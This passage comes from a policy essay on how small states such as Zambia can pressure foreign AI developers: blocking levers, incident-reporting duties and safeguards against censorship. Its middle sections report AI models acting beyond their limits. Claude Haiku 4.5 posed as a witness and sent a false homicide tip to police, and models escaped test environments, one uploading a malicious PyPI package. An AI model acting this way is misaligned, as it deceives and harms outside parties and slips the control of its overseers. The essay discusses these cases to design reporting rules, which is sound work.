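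The comparison leaves out precedent, which companies also care about. A company that gives in to Zambia could encourage fifty other governments, while one that leaves could make customers elsewhere nervous. The Grok blocks don't show which matters more. Malaysia has only about 35 million people, but it acted a day after Indonesia, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded alone.

### What each lever costs

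An importing state has six main ways to pressure a foreign developer. The costs below are rough judgments, since there seem to be no published figures.

| Lever | Cost to the regulator | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Network block | Days of legal work, then checks for workarounds | Everyone loses the service, including its harmless uses |
| Removal from app stores | Letters to Apple and Google, with no guarantee of a reply | New users can't install the app |
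| Payment block | Orders to banks and card issuers | Subscribers and local software companies lose paid access |
| Public procurement | One contract clause and someone to check it | Hospitals and schools may pay more or get a weaker product |
| Licences of local deployers | Inspections by bank or health regulators | Customers may lose a useful tool |
| Joint action by neighbours | Months of negotiation in advance | Any disruption spreads to several countries |

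The app stores are also run by foreign companies, so a small state may have no more influence over them than over the developer. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* (2026) reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok during the Grok affair. A Zambian ministry can make the same request but can't count on the companies to comply.

Payment blocks could restrict a company's paid features without shutting down its free ones. Once xAI had limited Grok's image tool to subscribers, for example, a government could have stopped local payments to the company and left the free chatbot running. People with foreign cards could still have paid, and existing subscriptions might have lasted until their next renewal. If a developer also sells API access, the same block would cut off every local start-up that builds on its model.

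Procurement rules and licences are the safest tools for a small regulator, because they apply to organisations within its reach and don't affect anyone else's use of chatbots. They would not have helped with Grok, though, because people were using it on their own phones.

Neighbouring states can combine their markets. Five states with 40,000 subscribers each would have as many subscribers as a single market of 200,000, provided that they all act. They could agree in advance that when one regulator publishes evidence of a serious fault, the others will decide within ten days whether to join its enforcement action. Each should keep the right to refuse, because otherwise one government's political quarrel with a developer could draw in the others.

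### Where the levers fail

If Grok's image tool had been an open-weight model, blocking xAI's website would not have affected the copies on people's computers. A regulator can still act against local companies that offer such a model as a service, but the developer may be unable to help even if it wants to.

Users can also get round a network block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. If a service has a million users and 5% of them do this, 50,000 still have access. The block could still greatly reduce a local harm such as bad medical advice. It would probably reduce sexualised images less, because people determined to make them have more reason to use a VPN. It would not protect against cyberattacks, since one skilled user is enough to carry them out.

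A company with no local assets can ignore a fine, since foreign courts rarely collect another government's penalties. A duty to appoint a local representative, like Vietnam's for some high-risk systems, gives the regulator a local contact, but the company can ignore that duty too. A network block doesn't depend on local assets, so it may be the only threat left, but it also hurts the public most.

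None of the six levers gives an importing state a say before release. The developer decides what to train a model on, which safeguards to add and whether to give it internet access during testing. If something goes wrong during testing, the importing state may not know. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted only after people had used Grok to make the images.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes how the model posed as someone who knew about a killing. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved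 homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a false homicide tip from its AI on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which covered this and other cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

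A randomly selected page could just as easily have belonged to the police in Lusaka. They probably wouldn't have noticed a message in their spam folder or guessed that an American company's model had written it. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has entries such as *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026), but it draws on news reports, so it can't list an incident that no journalist has heard of. In practice, the Lusaka police would have depended on Anthropic to find the message and tell them.

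Only the developer can search its transcripts for such incidents. After the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers worldwide download code. Anthropic says it notified all affected parties. But a developer may not be able to identify everyone who installed a public package, so notifying known victims privately might not be enough.

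### What an incident report must contain

The Philadelphia case suggests most of the content of a reporting duty.

| What happened | What the duty needs |
|---|---|
| The model was running a developer's task, not serving a customer | Cover testing and internal use as well as products |
| The tip did little or no damage | Count any unauthorised action on an outside system, however small the harm |
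| Detection and reporting took 81 days | Set one deadline for searching the logs and another for giving notice |
| The message was in a spam folder | Give the exact time, web address and text, so that the recipient can find it |

A deadline for searching matters because a reporting deadline that starts only on discovery rewards developers for not looking. If developers had been required to review every test with internet access within 30 days and report anything they found within 72 hours, the Philadelphia police would have heard by 20 August, 48 days earlier than they did.

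The notice should also name the model and version, list any data the model took or changed, state whether the activity has stopped, and give a contact who can answer technical questions. The developer should keep the logs and send a fuller report, perhaps within 30 days, explaining the cause and the fix.

The notice should go to both the affected organisation and a government contact point in the same country, because a small clinic, for example, may not understand it or have anyone to act on it. If the developer can't identify all the victims, it should also publish a warning. Reports of every small incident could overwhelm a ministry with three officials, so developers could immediately report only intrusions, lost data or continuing activity, and send harmless cases in a monthly list.

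Zambia would struggle to enforce this duty on its own, so it would be far more effective for California and the EU to require their developers to notify victims abroad on the same terms as victims at home. That would add little to the developers' work, since they have to investigate the incident anyway. Zambia could meanwhile tell its utilities and ministries to report suspicious automated activity to one national security team, which might spot a pattern that a single victim would miss.

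### Blocking powers and censorship

A government could use its power to block a chatbot that generates sexualised images of children to block one that criticises the president. Nigeria's government suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and kept it offline for about seven months. Premium Times reports that the deal the government claimed to have made with the company is still secret. A West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful.

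The laws behind the Grok blocks carry the same risk. Malaysian authorities have also used Section 233 against people who criticised politicians, and Indonesia's 2020 regulation covers material that disturbs public order, a term that could apply to almost anything. Chatbots increase the temptation to misuse these laws because people ask them about elections and corruption. A government could also keep a block in place until the developer changed its model's political answers, and users might never learn of the change.

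The argument for giving governments the power to block is that the images of women and children were real and the company's first replies were inadequate. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes all three blocks as conditional and corrective, meaning that access would return once the companies complied. The Philippine block lasted five days, but short blocks may only show that the company gave in quickly, not that the governments would have gone no further.

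Human rights law generally allows a government to restrict expression only if a law provides for it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Malaysia's regulator called its own block "preventive and proportionate", which shows why someone else should decide. A blocking law could limit the power in these ways:

- It lists the harms that justify a block, such as sexual images of children, and excludes political speech.
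- The regulator must first send the company a notice, except in an emergency, and must publish its reasons and the changes it wants.
- The block covers only the harmful feature where that is technically possible.
- It expires after 14 days unless a court renews it, and users as well as the company can challenge it.
- Any settlement is public.

Malaysia's block would have met the notice requirement, and the Philippine one would have ended well before the 14 days were up. Indonesia's lasted about three weeks, so the ministry would have had to justify it to a judge once, which seems reasonable. The publication rule would have required Nigeria's data commission to disclose the terms of its settlement with Meta.

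These limits offer little protection where judges do what ministers tell them. Such a state would be better off without a general power to block chatbots, even though it would then be less able to respond to another case like Grok. It could still put pressure on developers through procurement rules and the licences of banks and hospitals, without restricting what everyone else may read.
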